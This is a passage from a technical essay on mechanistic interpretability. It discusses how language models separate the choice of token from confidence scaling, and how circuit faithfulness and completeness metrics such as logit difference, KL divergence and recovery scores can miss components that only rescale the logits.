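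Tighidet and colleagues report shifts of 6.2% towards the context in Llama-3-8B, 3.3% in GPT-2 and 2% in Pythia-1.4B. In Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, ablating the entropy neurons changed more answers than about 99% of the random ablations did. The figures for Pythia-1.4B and Mistral-7B were 92.5% and 91%, which would not pass the usual 5% threshold for significance.

The changed answers in Llama-3-8B must come from the neurons' direct effect on the logits, because the model's final normalization has no bias that could change the ranking. In GPT-2, the LayerNorm bias could also change the ranking. The neurons selected in Llama-3-8B had relatively small output weights, so they lack one of the features originally used to identify entropy neurons.

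These results don't show that entropy neurons have a major influence on the choice. In Phi-1.5, 99.5% of the memorized answers and 99.5% of the copied ones stayed the same after the ablation. The answers that matched neither source may have had the smallest margins, where a slight direct effect is enough to change the chosen token. Comparing the margins before the ablation would test this. But ablating supposed confidence neurons did change some choices, so the separation is only approximate.

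### Calibration in the later layers

Joshi and colleagues proposed that models settle on an answer before they correct their confidence. Phi-2's accuracy on the humanities questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, levels off about two layers before its calibration error starts to fall. The gap is larger in Llama-3-8B, where accuracy levels off at layer 17 and calibration error rises between layers 25 and 28 before it falls. On four other datasets, accuracy tended to improve more gradually or stay poor, so the researchers could not isolate a separate correction of confidence.

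These curves depend on reading every layer through the final unembedding, which is trained only on the final state. An earlier layer may hold information in directions that the unembedding reads poorly, and its residual stream may have a different balance between visible and null-space parts. Accuracy depends only on which of the four answer letters scores highest, so a wrong scale can harm calibration without changing accuracy. The rise and fall could therefore come partly from the method of reading the layers. Fitting a separate temperature at each layer could show how much of the error comes from scale alone.

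The curves also involve no intervention. For that, Joshi and colleagues defined a "calibration direction" in Phi-2 as the average of the last three layers' changes to the residual stream, each scaled to length 1:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=29}^{31} \frac{A_i - A_{i-1}}{\lVert A_i - A_{i-1}\rVert}$$

Here $A_i$ is the residual stream after layer $i$. Adding a multiple of $\hat{c}$ to the stream lowered the calibration error without reducing accuracy. A direction computed from the humanities questions also worked on other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

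This intervention seems to change only confidence, but the evidence is limited. Joshi and colleagues show the improvement in plots, without numerical effect sizes, and report no comparison with random directions. That comparison matters because almost any large addition lengthens the residual stream. A vector half as long as the stream and at right angles to it increases the length by 12%. If the vector has little direct effect on the logits, this acts like a temperature of 1.12, which would improve the calibration of an overconfident model whatever the vector's direction. Unchanged accuracy is also weaker evidence than unchanged answers would be, because accuracy stays the same when as many answers become right as become wrong.

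Similar directions gave no consistent improvement in Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B. In Phi-2, the direction did not lie mainly in the unembedding's null space, so it probably does not work through entropy neurons alone. Discarding the smallest 5%, 10% or 15% of the unembedding's singular values hardly changed accuracy, but the calibration error rose at some layers and fell at others. The null space may therefore affect calibration, but these results do not show that it consistently improves calibration.

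### A probe for whether the model knows the answer

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether the same interventions affect answers and uncertainty. They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the share of correct answers from the last layer's output at the end of the question. The probe estimates the probability that the model knows the answer. This differs from the entropy of its next token, because a model can know a fact and still spread its probability over several ways of phrasing it.

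For the causal test, the researchers erased the embeddings of a question's subject, such as "Abdullah Ahmad Badawi" in a question about his religion, then restored the original internal state at one location at a time. If the same components support the answer and the uncertainty estimate, a restoration that brings the probability of the correct answer halfway back should do the same for the probe's output. In most cases across eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, this proportional relationship explained more than 60% of the variance in the answer's probability.

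The results were weaker when the researchers removed whole attention or MLP layers. Changes in the probe's output explained a median of 33% of the variance in accuracy, and did better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead removed random subsets of layers, the estimated effects on accuracy and on the probe were correlated in all but one combination.

Teplica and colleagues concluded that largely the same parts of the model handle answers and uncertainty. Their interventions are too coarse to show that the same heads or neurons handle both, because a single layer contains many heads and neurons. Setting a layer's output to zero can also damage the model's language in general, which would affect both measures even if they had no specific connection. And because the probe was trained to predict accuracy, its output would agree with accuracy to some extent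 anyway.

The study measures answering by the probability of a correct answer, which depends on confidence as well as choice, because a higher temperature can lower it without changing the top token. The probe reads the last layer's output before the unembedding, so rescaling the final logits would not affect it. The study is good evidence against fully separate routes for recalling a fact and estimating whether the model can recall it, but it does not test the final scaling of the logits.

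One exception was the question of who owns Google Street View. Restoring only the token "Google" raised the probe's confidence but lowered the probability of the correct answer, "Google", below its level with the subject erased. Teplica and colleagues suggest that heads like the Negative Name Movers in the IOI circuit may suppress the copied word. Because the two measures moved in opposite directions, they cannot depend on exactly the same computation.

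### Confidence that the model states

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied confidence that a model expresses in words or numbers. They gave Gemma 3 27B a question and the model's own earlier answer, and asked it to rate its confidence. The model might work out its confidence only when it has to write the rating, or it might evaluate the answer automatically and retrieve the result later.

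The evidence favours the second possibility. Adding a high- or low-confidence direction at the line break after the answer shifted the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Where the model starts to write the rating, the same steering worked best in later layers, 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. Swapping the line break's activations between questions with high and low ratings moved the recipient's rating towards the donor's, even though the recipient's question and answer stayed the same.

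With a shorter prompt, blocking attention from the rating position to the line break changed up to 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% for a control token. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer had a similar effect in earlier layers. The information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the rating.

Intervening at the position just before the answer, where the model produces the probabilities for the answer's first token, did not affect the confidence rating. The probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues concluded that stated confidence mainly reflects an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, separate from the process that generates the answer.

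This is close to an intervention that changes the choice without changing confidence, but the answer was already in the prompt, so the choice could not change. If the model had generated a different answer, the line break would have followed different tokens, and the rating might have changed too.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found almost no alignment between the direction that best predicts accuracy and the one that best predicts stated confidence, with a cosine that stayed below 0.04. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine near zero, so this result does not show that the model uses the two independently.

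Their steering experiments are more informative. When Llama-3.1-8B only had to rate its confidence on mathematics questions, without answering them, steering moved the average rating from 18% to 86%. When models had to solve the problem and rate their confidence together, stronger steering also reduced accuracy, so the intervention that had seemed specific to confidence affected the choice of answer too.

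*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a third meaning of confidence. In a task where Gemma 3 27B could decline to answer, the paper measured the difference between the model's confidence in its best answer and in abstaining. Steering the model from low to high confidence raised the share of questions it answered from 33.5% to 93%, while accuracy on those questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. Accuracy may have fallen because the model answered harder questions, not because individual answers changed. But moving probability from "abstain" to an answer is already a form of selection at the level of the logits, since abstaining is one of the options.

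Changing only the prompt can also make stated confidence diverge from token probabilities. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), attitude cues in the prompt raised models' reported confidence and weakened its correlation with their token probabilities. Telling the models to match their reported confidence to their softmax probabilities did not significantly improve the correlation. Experiments on how a model states its confidence therefore cannot settle how it scales its logits, or vice versa.

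### Changing the choice while keeping the confidence

None of these experiments uses an internal intervention to change the chosen token while keeping the confidence the same. Ablation is poorly suited to this because removing the evidence for a token usually also flattens the distribution. Replacing the evidence for one token with equally strong evidence for another would be a better test.

A researcher could use induction in GPT-2 Small to test whether the choice of token and the confidence in it can vary separately. The test would find positions in two repeated passages where the model is equally confident about different tokens, and insert the induction heads' outputs from the first passage into the second. Neuron 2378 stayed at an activation of about 8 when it received L5H1's average output, so it would probably respond little to the exchange. If the top token changed to the one from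 the first passage and the entropy stayed the same, the choice would depend on which token the heads copy, and the confidence on whether they are copying. This would separate the two signals, but it would not show that different parts of the network compute them, because the same heads would still supply both.

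## What attribution methods and faithfulness scores can detect

The proposed test on repeated text would replace the evidence for one token with equally strong evidence for another, so a researcher has to measure the winning token and the confidence separately. Most circuit studies report only one number. Some of these numbers stay the same when all the logits grow or shrink by the same factor, and others change as much as they would if the model had started to favour a different token.

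### Six measures on the same logits

In this example, the logits are again 4, 3 and 1, the first token is correct, and a researcher compares it with the second. The table shows changes made by three different components. One component halves all the logits by writing only to the null space. Another adds 1.8 to the third logit. The last lowers the first logit by 1 and raises the second by 1, which swaps their values.

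| Measure | Original | All logits halved | Third logit raised | First two swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top token | first | first | first | second |
| Logit difference | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Normalized logit difference | 100% | 50% | 100% | −100% |
| Probability of the correct token | 70.5% | 54.7% | 59.9% | 25.9% |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Direct attribution to the component, for the logit difference | – | 0 | 0 | −2 |

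Scaling never changes top-token accuracy, and selection changes it only when the top token changes. The metric does take the whole vocabulary into account. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) report in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that GPT-2 Small completes 92% of their indirect object prompts correctly when it always outputs its top token, while the much larger Llama-3.1 8B completes 71%. The larger model may more often prefer a word that is not a name.

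The logit difference responds to both roles, but only for the two tokens that the researcher picked. Normalizing it means dividing by the full model's value, which removes a scale factor only if the circuit and the full model share it. If a circuit produces logits half as large as the model's, the normalized difference is 50%, the same as if the circuit had lost half the evidence for the correct token.

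All three changes lower the correct token's probability, and we can't tell from the 54.7% or the 59.9% which kind of change produced it. Probability also saturates. With two tokens, raising the logit difference from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the favoured token's probability, but raising it from 4 to 5 adds only about one. Sharpening the distribution can also lower the correct token's probability if that token's logit is below the average logit, weighted by the model's probabilities.

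The KL divergence responds to every kind of change in the output, but small scaling errors barely affect it. If the logits are multiplied by $1+\varepsilon$, Xu's Fisher term gives a divergence of roughly $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_p(z)$. For the logits 4, 3 and 1, a 10% scaling error changes every logit difference by 10% but gives a divergence of only 0.002 nats.

### Why a fixed divisor leaves out scaling

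The zero for the first component in the last row follows from the way direct logit attribution works. Let $r$ be the final state, $c$ the output that one component added to it, and $W$ the unembedding with the normalization's learned weights folded in. Let $S$ be the divisor with the component present and $S'$ the divisor without it. Attribution credits the component with $Wc/S$. Baroni and colleagues compare this with the direct effect, which they find by subtracting $c$ from the final state and normalizing again. Without a bias, the direct effect is

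$$\frac{Wr}{S} - \frac{W(r-c)}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\cdot\frac{Wc}{S} + \left(1-\frac{S}{S'}\right)z$$

The first term is the attributed amount, slightly rescaled. The second is a multiple of the model's entire logit vector $z$, and it appears because the component changed the divisor. Attribution omits this second term, which is the whole effect when $c$ is in the null space of $W$, because $Wc$ is then zero.

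In the earlier example, a neuron that raised the null part from 6 to 15 lengthened the state from 10 to 17, so $S/S'$ is 1.7 and the direct effect is $-0.7z$. A logit difference that is 0.59 with the neuron would be 1 without it. The neuron therefore lowers the difference by 0.41, but attribution assigns it zero.

Attribution patching can detect part of this effect. It multiplies the planned change in an activation by the gradient of the output measure to estimate what that change would do. If the gradient passes through the divisor, the method predicts that removing the neuron would enlarge the logits by 47%, but the true figure is 70%. The estimate is too low because the gradient describes only the first small step of the change. For a write at right angles to the state, the estimate would be zero.

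Researchers had suspected that normalization was a main cause of errors in attribution patching. The worst case is the final state's own direction, because lengthening the state along it doesn't change the normalized result. Baroni and colleagues tested this suspicion on 480 indirect object prompts, patching the residual stream before each layer of GPT-2 Small. Estimates were no more accurate for the model without LayerNorm than for the control that kept it. The errors in this experiment must come mostly from other nonlinear steps, so treating LayerNorm's divisor accurately would not be enough to make gradient estimates reliable.

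The same issue arises in attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers published in 2025. These diagrams link features inside a model to its output on one prompt. According to Baroni and colleagues, the most common approximation in interpretability work is to treat the normalization scale as constant. In a graph that does this, a feature that writes only to the null space has no direct link to any logit, even if the feature halves every logit.

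### The size of the attribution error in GPT-2 Small

Attribution can also be wrong for components that do promote particular tokens, because these components also change the length of the state. Baroni and colleagues measured this error for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 passages of 512 tokens, using the logit of the correct next token. They divided the average absolute gap between attribution and direct effect by the average size of the direct effect.

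| Version of GPT-2 Small | Attribution error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 30–66% |
| Further training, LayerNorm kept | 58% | 39–75% |
| Further training, LayerNorm removed | 0% | 0–0% |

The control shows that further training did not remove the error. Only the constant divisor did.

The 49% is a ratio of two averages, so a few heads or tokens with large gaps can dominate it, and attribution is not necessarily off by half for each head. It also measures error in the correct token's own logit. For a difference between two tokens' logits, the dropped term is $(1-S/S')$ times that difference, and the difference is often smaller than either logit. An analysis of "Mary" against "John" might therefore have a smaller error, though Baroni and colleagues did not report one for logit differences. Because they studied heads, the figure does not cover entropy neurons, where attribution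 misses nearly all of the effect.

### Apparent repair through normalization

Ablation has a different problem, because it usually changes the divisor along with everything else. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced single heads' outputs with outputs from unrelated text and compared the fall in the correct token's logit with the head's lost direct contribution. If a head contributed 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, other changes in the computation have made up the remaining 0.3, an effect they call self-repair.

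They had expected later heads and MLPs to do nearly all of this. But in Pythia models the attention heads and the MLP of a layer work in parallel, so only the final normalization comes after a head in the last layer, and some of those heads showed self-repair as well. With $\Delta D$ for the change in the head's direct contribution, measured at the original divisor, the change in the correct token's logit $z_y$ in the last layer is

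$$\Delta z_y = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)z_y + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

A head that helps to predict the right token often writes in much the same direction as other components. Removing its output shortens the state, so $S'$ is smaller than $S$ and the normalization scales up what remains. If the correct token's logit is 10 and the head contributed 0.5 of it, a ratio $S/S'$ of only 1.02 makes the logit fall by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

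Rushing and Nanda checked the ratio for one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct contribution was largest. The ratio was above 1 for 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with one from other text, 99% when they used its average output, and 100% when they used zeros. For another head in that layer, using zeros sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting it, which is another reason to avoid zero ablation.

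Rushing and Nanda estimated how much the divisor contributes across models by adding up the changes in all later heads and MLPs and assigning the remaining self-repair to the final normalization. On average, across many layers, this remainder was about 30% of a head's direct contribution. Their introduction and discussion describe the figure as a share of the self-repair, but the calculation divides by the direct contribution. They also limited the value for each token to between 0 and 100%, which biases the average upwards in data this noisy because every negative value becomes zero. They treat the 30% as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise estimate.

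Later components account for much of the rest. Some neurons in the last MLP normally counteract a head's output, and they do so less when that output is removed. For one late head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the lost contribution in over 40% of the cases examined. Unlike the divisor, such a neuron changes particular logits and can help restore the model's choice of token.

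Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10 and its rival 9, and a head supplies 1.5 of the 10. Without the head, the logits are 8.5 and 9, so the rival wins. If removing the head also shortens the state, and normalization therefore enlarges both logits by 5%, they become 8.925 and 9.45. This rescaling makes the model more confident in the wrong token, because the rival's lead grows from 0.5 to 0.525. Judged by the correct token's logit alone, however, 28% of the loss appears to have been repaired, because that logit has fallen by 1.075 instead of 1.5.

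Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing LayerNorm during an ablation to keep the model closer to its normal operation. This is sensible for finding which tokens a head supports, but it would also remove nearly all of an entropy neuron's effect. Running the ablation with both the original LayerNorm divisor and a new one, as Stolfo and colleagues did for neurons, captures both effects.

### A circuit that recovers 150% of the logit difference

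Scores for whole circuits also combine selection and scaling. Suppose a model has only two plausible tokens, with a logit difference of 2, and a circuit run on its own gives a difference of 3. The circuit picks the same token as the model, so it counts as a match under top-token accuracy, but it recovers 150% of the logit difference. The model gives that token a probability of 0.88 and the circuit gives it 0.95, so the KL divergence from the model to the circuit is about 0.04 nats.

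Dividing the circuit's logits by 1.5 removes the error completely. With two tokens, rescaling always works if both distributions have the same most likely token, because the centred logits lie on a single line and so differ only in scale. With three or more tokens, rescaling may leave some error. In the next table, the model's logits are 4, 3 and 1, and the circuit's are 8, 6 and 5.

| Output | Recovery | First token | Second token | Third token | KL from the model |
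|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | – | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% | – |
| Circuit | 200% | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% | 0.080 |
| Circuit's logits times 0.70 | 141% | 73.2% | 17.9% | 8.9% | 0.037 |
| Circuit's logits times 0.5 | 100% | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% | 0.063 |

Multiplying the circuit's logits by about 0.70 brings the circuit as close to the model as any rescaling can, reducing the gap from 0.080 to 0.037 nats. The rest of the gap remains because the circuit puts the third token too close to the second, an error in the direction $u$. Halving the logits would give a perfect recovery score but a worse match to the model's probabilities.

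The split is exact. Write $p$ for the model's distribution, $q_\beta$ for the circuit's distribution after a factor $\beta$ multiplies its logits, and $\beta^*$ for the best factor. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_1) = \mathrm{KL}(q_{\beta^*}\,\|\,q_1) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_{\beta^*})$$

The first term on the right is the error that rescaling removes. The equation holds because $\log q_{\beta^*} - \log q_1$ equals the circuit's logits times $\beta^*-1$, plus a constant, and the circuit's logits have the same average under $p$ and $q_{\beta^*}$ at the best factor $\beta^*$. This equality of averages is the condition for the best temperature from the section on definitions, with the model's probabilities in place of the tokens that came next.

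This split is my illustration, not an established way to score circuits. It needs a positive $\beta^*$, which exists only if the circuit's logits have a higher average under the model's distribution than under a uniform one. A researcher would also have to choose between one factor for all prompts and a separate factor for each. A shared factor could correct a circuit that is always too confident, while separate factors would also correct errors that vary with the context, including any caused by a missing entropy neuron.

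The split also does not identify the missing component. A circuit that leaves out half of the evidence for "Mary" over "John" has too small a logit difference, and if no other token matters, the whole error counts as scale. The two terms only describe how the circuit's output differs from the model's, so finding the cause still requires an ablation.

### Logit difference or KL divergence

The case for KL divergence comes mainly from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), which introduced ACDC, an algorithm that finds circuits automatically. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards through the connections between components. It replaces the value each connection carries with the one from a prompt that lacks the behaviour, such as a prompt with three different names. If this raises the KL divergence from the full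 model by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently.

Conmy and colleagues recommend KL divergence because it applies to any next-token prediction and does not require a researcher to pick a wrong answer. It also reaches its minimum when the output matches the full model's exactly, whereas a logit difference can exceed the full model's value. During one run of an early version of ACDC, the logit difference on the indirect object task ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, compared with about 3.55 for the full model. When the value is too high, the algorithm discards components that it would keep if the value were too low, so the result depends on the order in which it tests them.

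Conmy and colleagues compared the metrics by measuring how well the automatic methods recovered the connections that earlier researchers had found by hand, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the indirect object task, ACDC scored 0.87 with KL divergence and 0.59 with the logit difference. A gradient-based method did better with the logit difference (0.84) than with KL (0.79). Conmy and colleagues call KL the "least flawed" of the metrics they tried, and the mixed scores don't support a stronger claim. The hand-found circuit is also an imperfect standard, since its discoverers may have missed connections or included unnecessary ones.

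The Negative Name Mover Heads lower the correct name's logit, so removing them improves the logit difference, and ACDC never recovered them when it optimized that metric. Removing them increases the KL divergence because the output moves away from the full model's, but ACDC with KL found them only at very small thresholds. An algorithm that uses KL can therefore drop components that restrain confidence, and the quadratic formula for small errors of scale suggests that the same could happen to entropy neurons.

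By contrast, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) compares logit difference with probability and, as Mueller and colleagues report, recommends logit difference on empirical grounds. By definition, when the divisor is fixed, each component's contributions to the logit difference add up, and a contribution of 1 counts the same whether the model is unsure or nearly certain. The metric is therefore convenient for finding the components that favour "Mary" over "John", but it is less suitable for checking whether a circuit reproduces the model's whole prediction.

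### Recovery scores far above 100%

Miller and colleagues found that overshooting is common. Wang and colleagues got their 87% for the indirect object circuit by ablating whole heads, but their description of the circuit specifies connections between heads at particular token positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated all other connections at those positions, which matches the description better, the median recovery was well over 100%.

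On some single prompts, recovery reached tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the ratio's denominator, the model's own logit difference, is close to zero. If the model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, recovery is 20,000%, even though a difference of 2 in favor of the right name is ordinary.

The order of averaging matters for the same reason. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives a recovery of 98%. Averaging the recovery for each prompt gives 538%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. Miller and colleagues obtained substantially higher scores with the second, and they also found that the circuit matched the model's logit difference on average but not on many individual prompts.

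A recovery above 100% could mean that the circuit leaves out components that support the wrong name or components that restrain the overall scale. The ablation could also have changed the length of the final state. Miller and colleagues did not test for scale, and the logit difference between two names cannot separate these explanations. Repeating the measurement with the full model's final divisor would show how much of the excess comes from the change in length. Comparing the logits of all tokens would show whether a common scaling factor explains the rest.

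### Performing the task and matching the model

Part of the dispute arises because researchers want two different things from a faithfulness score. Some look for the components that help a model do a task, and others want to reproduce everything the model does, including what makes it perform worse. Mueller and colleagues argue that both goals are legitimate and that one score should not serve for both. They start from the ratio

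$$f = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is a logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full network and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated. They calculate $f$ for circuits of different sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. The area under the resulting curve, which they call the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), measures performance, and higher is better. The area between the curve and the line $f=1$, the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), measures the mismatch with the model, and zero is best.

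At a size where $f$ is 1.5, a circuit adds more to its CPR than a perfect copy of the model would, while CMD counts an error of 0.5. Leaving out a component that restrains confidence can therefore improve CPR and worsen CMD. CMD is the better choice for studying how the model arrives at its confidence.

But CMD still relies on a logit difference. In the first table of this section, raising the third logit leaves the difference at 1, so CMD would show no error even though the entropy rises from 0.71 to 0.95. Two errors can also cancel. If a circuit supplies half the evidence for "Mary" and also lacks a component that halves all the logits, its logit difference equals the model's and $f$ is 1. But its log odds between other pairs of tokens may be twice the model's.

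*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) also separates how well a circuit performs from how closely it follows the model. One of its tests checks whether the circuit outperforms the model on individual prompts about as often as the model outperforms the circuit. Two circuits built by hand into small models passed this test, but four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers, including the one for indirect objects, did not.

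Counting how often a circuit beats the model detects a consistent error of scale but misses one that changes direction from prompt to prompt. Suppose performance is measured by logit difference. A circuit whose logit difference is always 1.5 times the model's would fail this test, because it would beat the model on every prompt the model gets right. A circuit that recovered 150% on half of the prompts and 50% on the other half would pass, and its average recovery would be 100%. Yet if the model's logit difference were 2 on every prompt and no other tokens mattered, the average KL divergence for this second circuit would be 0.054 nats.

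### KL divergence when the model is nearly certain

KL divergence has its own weakness when a model puts almost all its probability on one token. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) encountered it in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, while studying whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer. They blocked the answer's direct access to the prompt, leaving only the reasoning, and used KL divergence to measure how much the answer's distribution changed. In a model they had trained to repair code, the KL divergence depended strongly, but not monotonically, on the entropy of the original answer. A gradient-based measure varied more smoothly with entropy.

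They attribute this to the difficulty of comparing sharply peaked distributions. Their experiments did not involve circuits, but a similar dependence appears in the two-token example if the circuit's logit difference is always 150% of the model's:

| Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Model's top probability | KL from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 62% | 0.007 |
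| 2 | 3 | 88% | 0.041 |
| 10 | 15 | 99.995% | 0.0002 |

The proportional error is the same in every row, but the divergence first rises and then falls almost to zero. When the choice of token is reversed, the divergence instead grows with the logit difference. Reversing a difference of 2 gives a divergence of 1.5 nats, and reversing a difference of 10 gives about 10. If prompts vary widely in confidence, a few confident reversals can therefore make up most of the average divergence, while large proportional errors of scale on other confident prompts add almost nothing.

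The tiny divergence in the last row is reasonable as a measure of next-token prediction, because both distributions give nearly the same result. But it would be misleading as evidence that the circuit contains the mechanism that sets the scale. Testing that mechanism requires prompts on which the model is uncertain enough for a change of scale to affect the probabilities.

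## Whether a circuit that explains only the choice is complete

A circuit can reproduce a model's output and still leave out components that the model uses. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed completeness as a separate requirement for their indirect object circuit. They remove the same components from the circuit $C$ and from the full model $M$, and check whether the two still behave alike. A complete circuit keeps

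$$\bigl|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)\bigr|$$

small for every subset $K$ of $C$. Here $F$ is the average logit difference between the right and the wrong name, and $C\setminus K$ is the circuit without the components in $K$. If $K$ is empty, the formula measures faithfulness.

Suppose a model has two identical pathways, each of which produces a logit difference of 3.5 on its own, and the two together also produce 3.5. A circuit with only the first pathway matches the model's output, so it is perfectly faithful. If the first pathway is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit's logit difference falls to 0, while the model's stays at 3.5 because it still has the second pathway. This gap of 3.5 shows that the circuit is incomplete.

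Checking every subset is impractical because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and a greedy search that added components to $K$ one at a time to maximise the gap. The random subsets and whole classes gave small gaps. The greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference, or a factor of about 22 in the odds. Most of these subsets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. By this criterion, the circuit is incomplete even as an account of how attention heads favour "Mary" over "John".

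The test covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs and the final normalization running in both the circuit and the model, so any entropy neurons in the last MLP were active in both. A small gap between the two would not have shown that the explanation could leave out these neurons.

### How the metric changes the verdict

Suppose one component raises the logit for "Mary" to 4 above the logit for "John", another halves all the logits through the final normalization, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The circuit in the table contains only the first component.

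| Metric | Model | Circuit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top token | Mary | Mary | none |
| Logit difference | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 88.1% | 98.2% | 10.1 points |
| KL divergence from the model | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Removing the first component from both the circuit and the full model leaves even odds in each, so no other choice of $K$ reveals a gap. The circuit is complete if $F$ measures the top token and incomplete if $F$ is one of the other metrics.

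Even the logit difference can miss a scaling component, because Wang and colleagues average it over prompts before comparing the circuit with the model. Suppose the second component halves the logits on half of the prompts and multiplies them by 1.5 on the rest, and ablating it sets the factor to 1. If the circuit's logit difference is 4 on every prompt, the model's is 2 or 6, which also averages to 4. The gap between the averages is zero, although the circuit is off by 2 on every prompt. Averaging the absolute gaps from each prompt instead would give 2.

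### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about redundant pathways like those in the first example. It describes three ways in which several components can feed into a later one. At an AND gate, the later component needs all its inputs. At an OR gate, any one input is enough. At an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately to a sum.

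Most circuit searches use noising, which means running the model on a normal prompt, replacing one connection's activation with its value from a corrupted prompt, and checking whether the output changes. Denoising starts from the corrupted prompt and restores one normal activation. Chen and colleagues built a one-layer toy transformer with two attention heads to show what each method finds.

| Gate | Output with both heads | Output with one head | Output with neither |
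|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

Noising removes one of two active heads. At the OR gate, the other head keeps the output at 1, so both heads seem unimportant when tested this way. Denoising activates one head in a run where neither is active, which has no effect at the AND gate. Both methods detect the heads at the ADDER gate.

ACDC, which uses noising, still finds one of the two heads at an OR gate. It removes connections permanently as it goes, so once it has discarded one head, the other becomes essential. The order of the search determines which head it keeps. A gradient-based method that estimates each connection's effect with all the others in place finds neither.

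Chen and colleagues recommend running noising and denoising together. They tested this in GPT-2 Small on indirect objects, on agreement between subject and object ("Many girls insulted themselves"), and on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the year has to be later than 1517. Removing a circuit found by the combined method damaged performance more than removing a noising circuit with the same number of connections. The combined method's circuits also varied less between runs, but their faithfulness was about the same. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to demonstrate an advantage over existing circuits.

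The gates seem to reflect the actual functions of heads in the indirect object circuit. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one S-Inhibition Head. AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. For example, a Name Mover Head needed input from both an S-Inhibition Head and an induction head.

Chen and colleagues claim that any circuit is a combination of these gates, but a component that multiplies the logits fits none of them. In the earlier example, one component supplies a lead of 4 and a neuron halves it to 2. Replacing the neuron's activation raises the lead to 4, so noising finds the neuron. Restoring the neuron in a run without the first component leaves the lead at 0, so denoising misses it. Chen and colleagues classify connections that only noising finds as parts of AND gates. That would imply that the output needs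 this neuron, but removing the neuron doubles the lead.

That example assumes the neuron's activation differs between the normal and the corrupted prompt. If the neuron responds to something the two prompts share, swapping its activation changes nothing and both methods miss it. The searches also treat each MLP layer as one unit, so even a search that keeps the last MLP does not show whether the layer promotes particular tokens or rescales all of them.

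Chen and colleagues also measure completeness differently from Wang and colleagues. They remove the whole circuit from the model and check that the model can no longer do the task. In the example, removing the component that favours "Mary" leaves the neuron with nothing to halve. The model then fails the task completely, so the circuit counts as complete even though it omits the neuron. This test can find a missing backup pathway, but not a missing component that only rescales.

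### The argument for incompleteness

The case against a circuit that covers only the choice of token has three premises:

1. A circuit for next-token prediction should explain the model's output distribution.
2. Components that scale the logits change this distribution substantially.
3. A complete explanation includes every component that makes a substantial difference to what it explains.

It follows that a circuit without the scaling components is incomplete. The reasoning is valid, but each premise is open to challenge.

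### Explaining why one token beats another

A researcher may want to explain only why the model favours "Mary" over "John", not the whole distribution. The philosopher Peter Lipton argues in *Making a Difference* that many explanations answer contrastive questions of this kind, and that a cause can explain an event relative to one alternative but not another. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but it doesn't explain why India had a famine when another country with a drought did not.

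On Lipton's account, explaining a contrast requires citing a cause that made the difference between the two cases. He uses an example from David Lewis, who visited Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. Lewis wanted to go somewhere he had good friends, but he had them at both places, so this wish doesn't explain the contrast. An invitation from Monash explains it, provided Oxford didn't invite him too.

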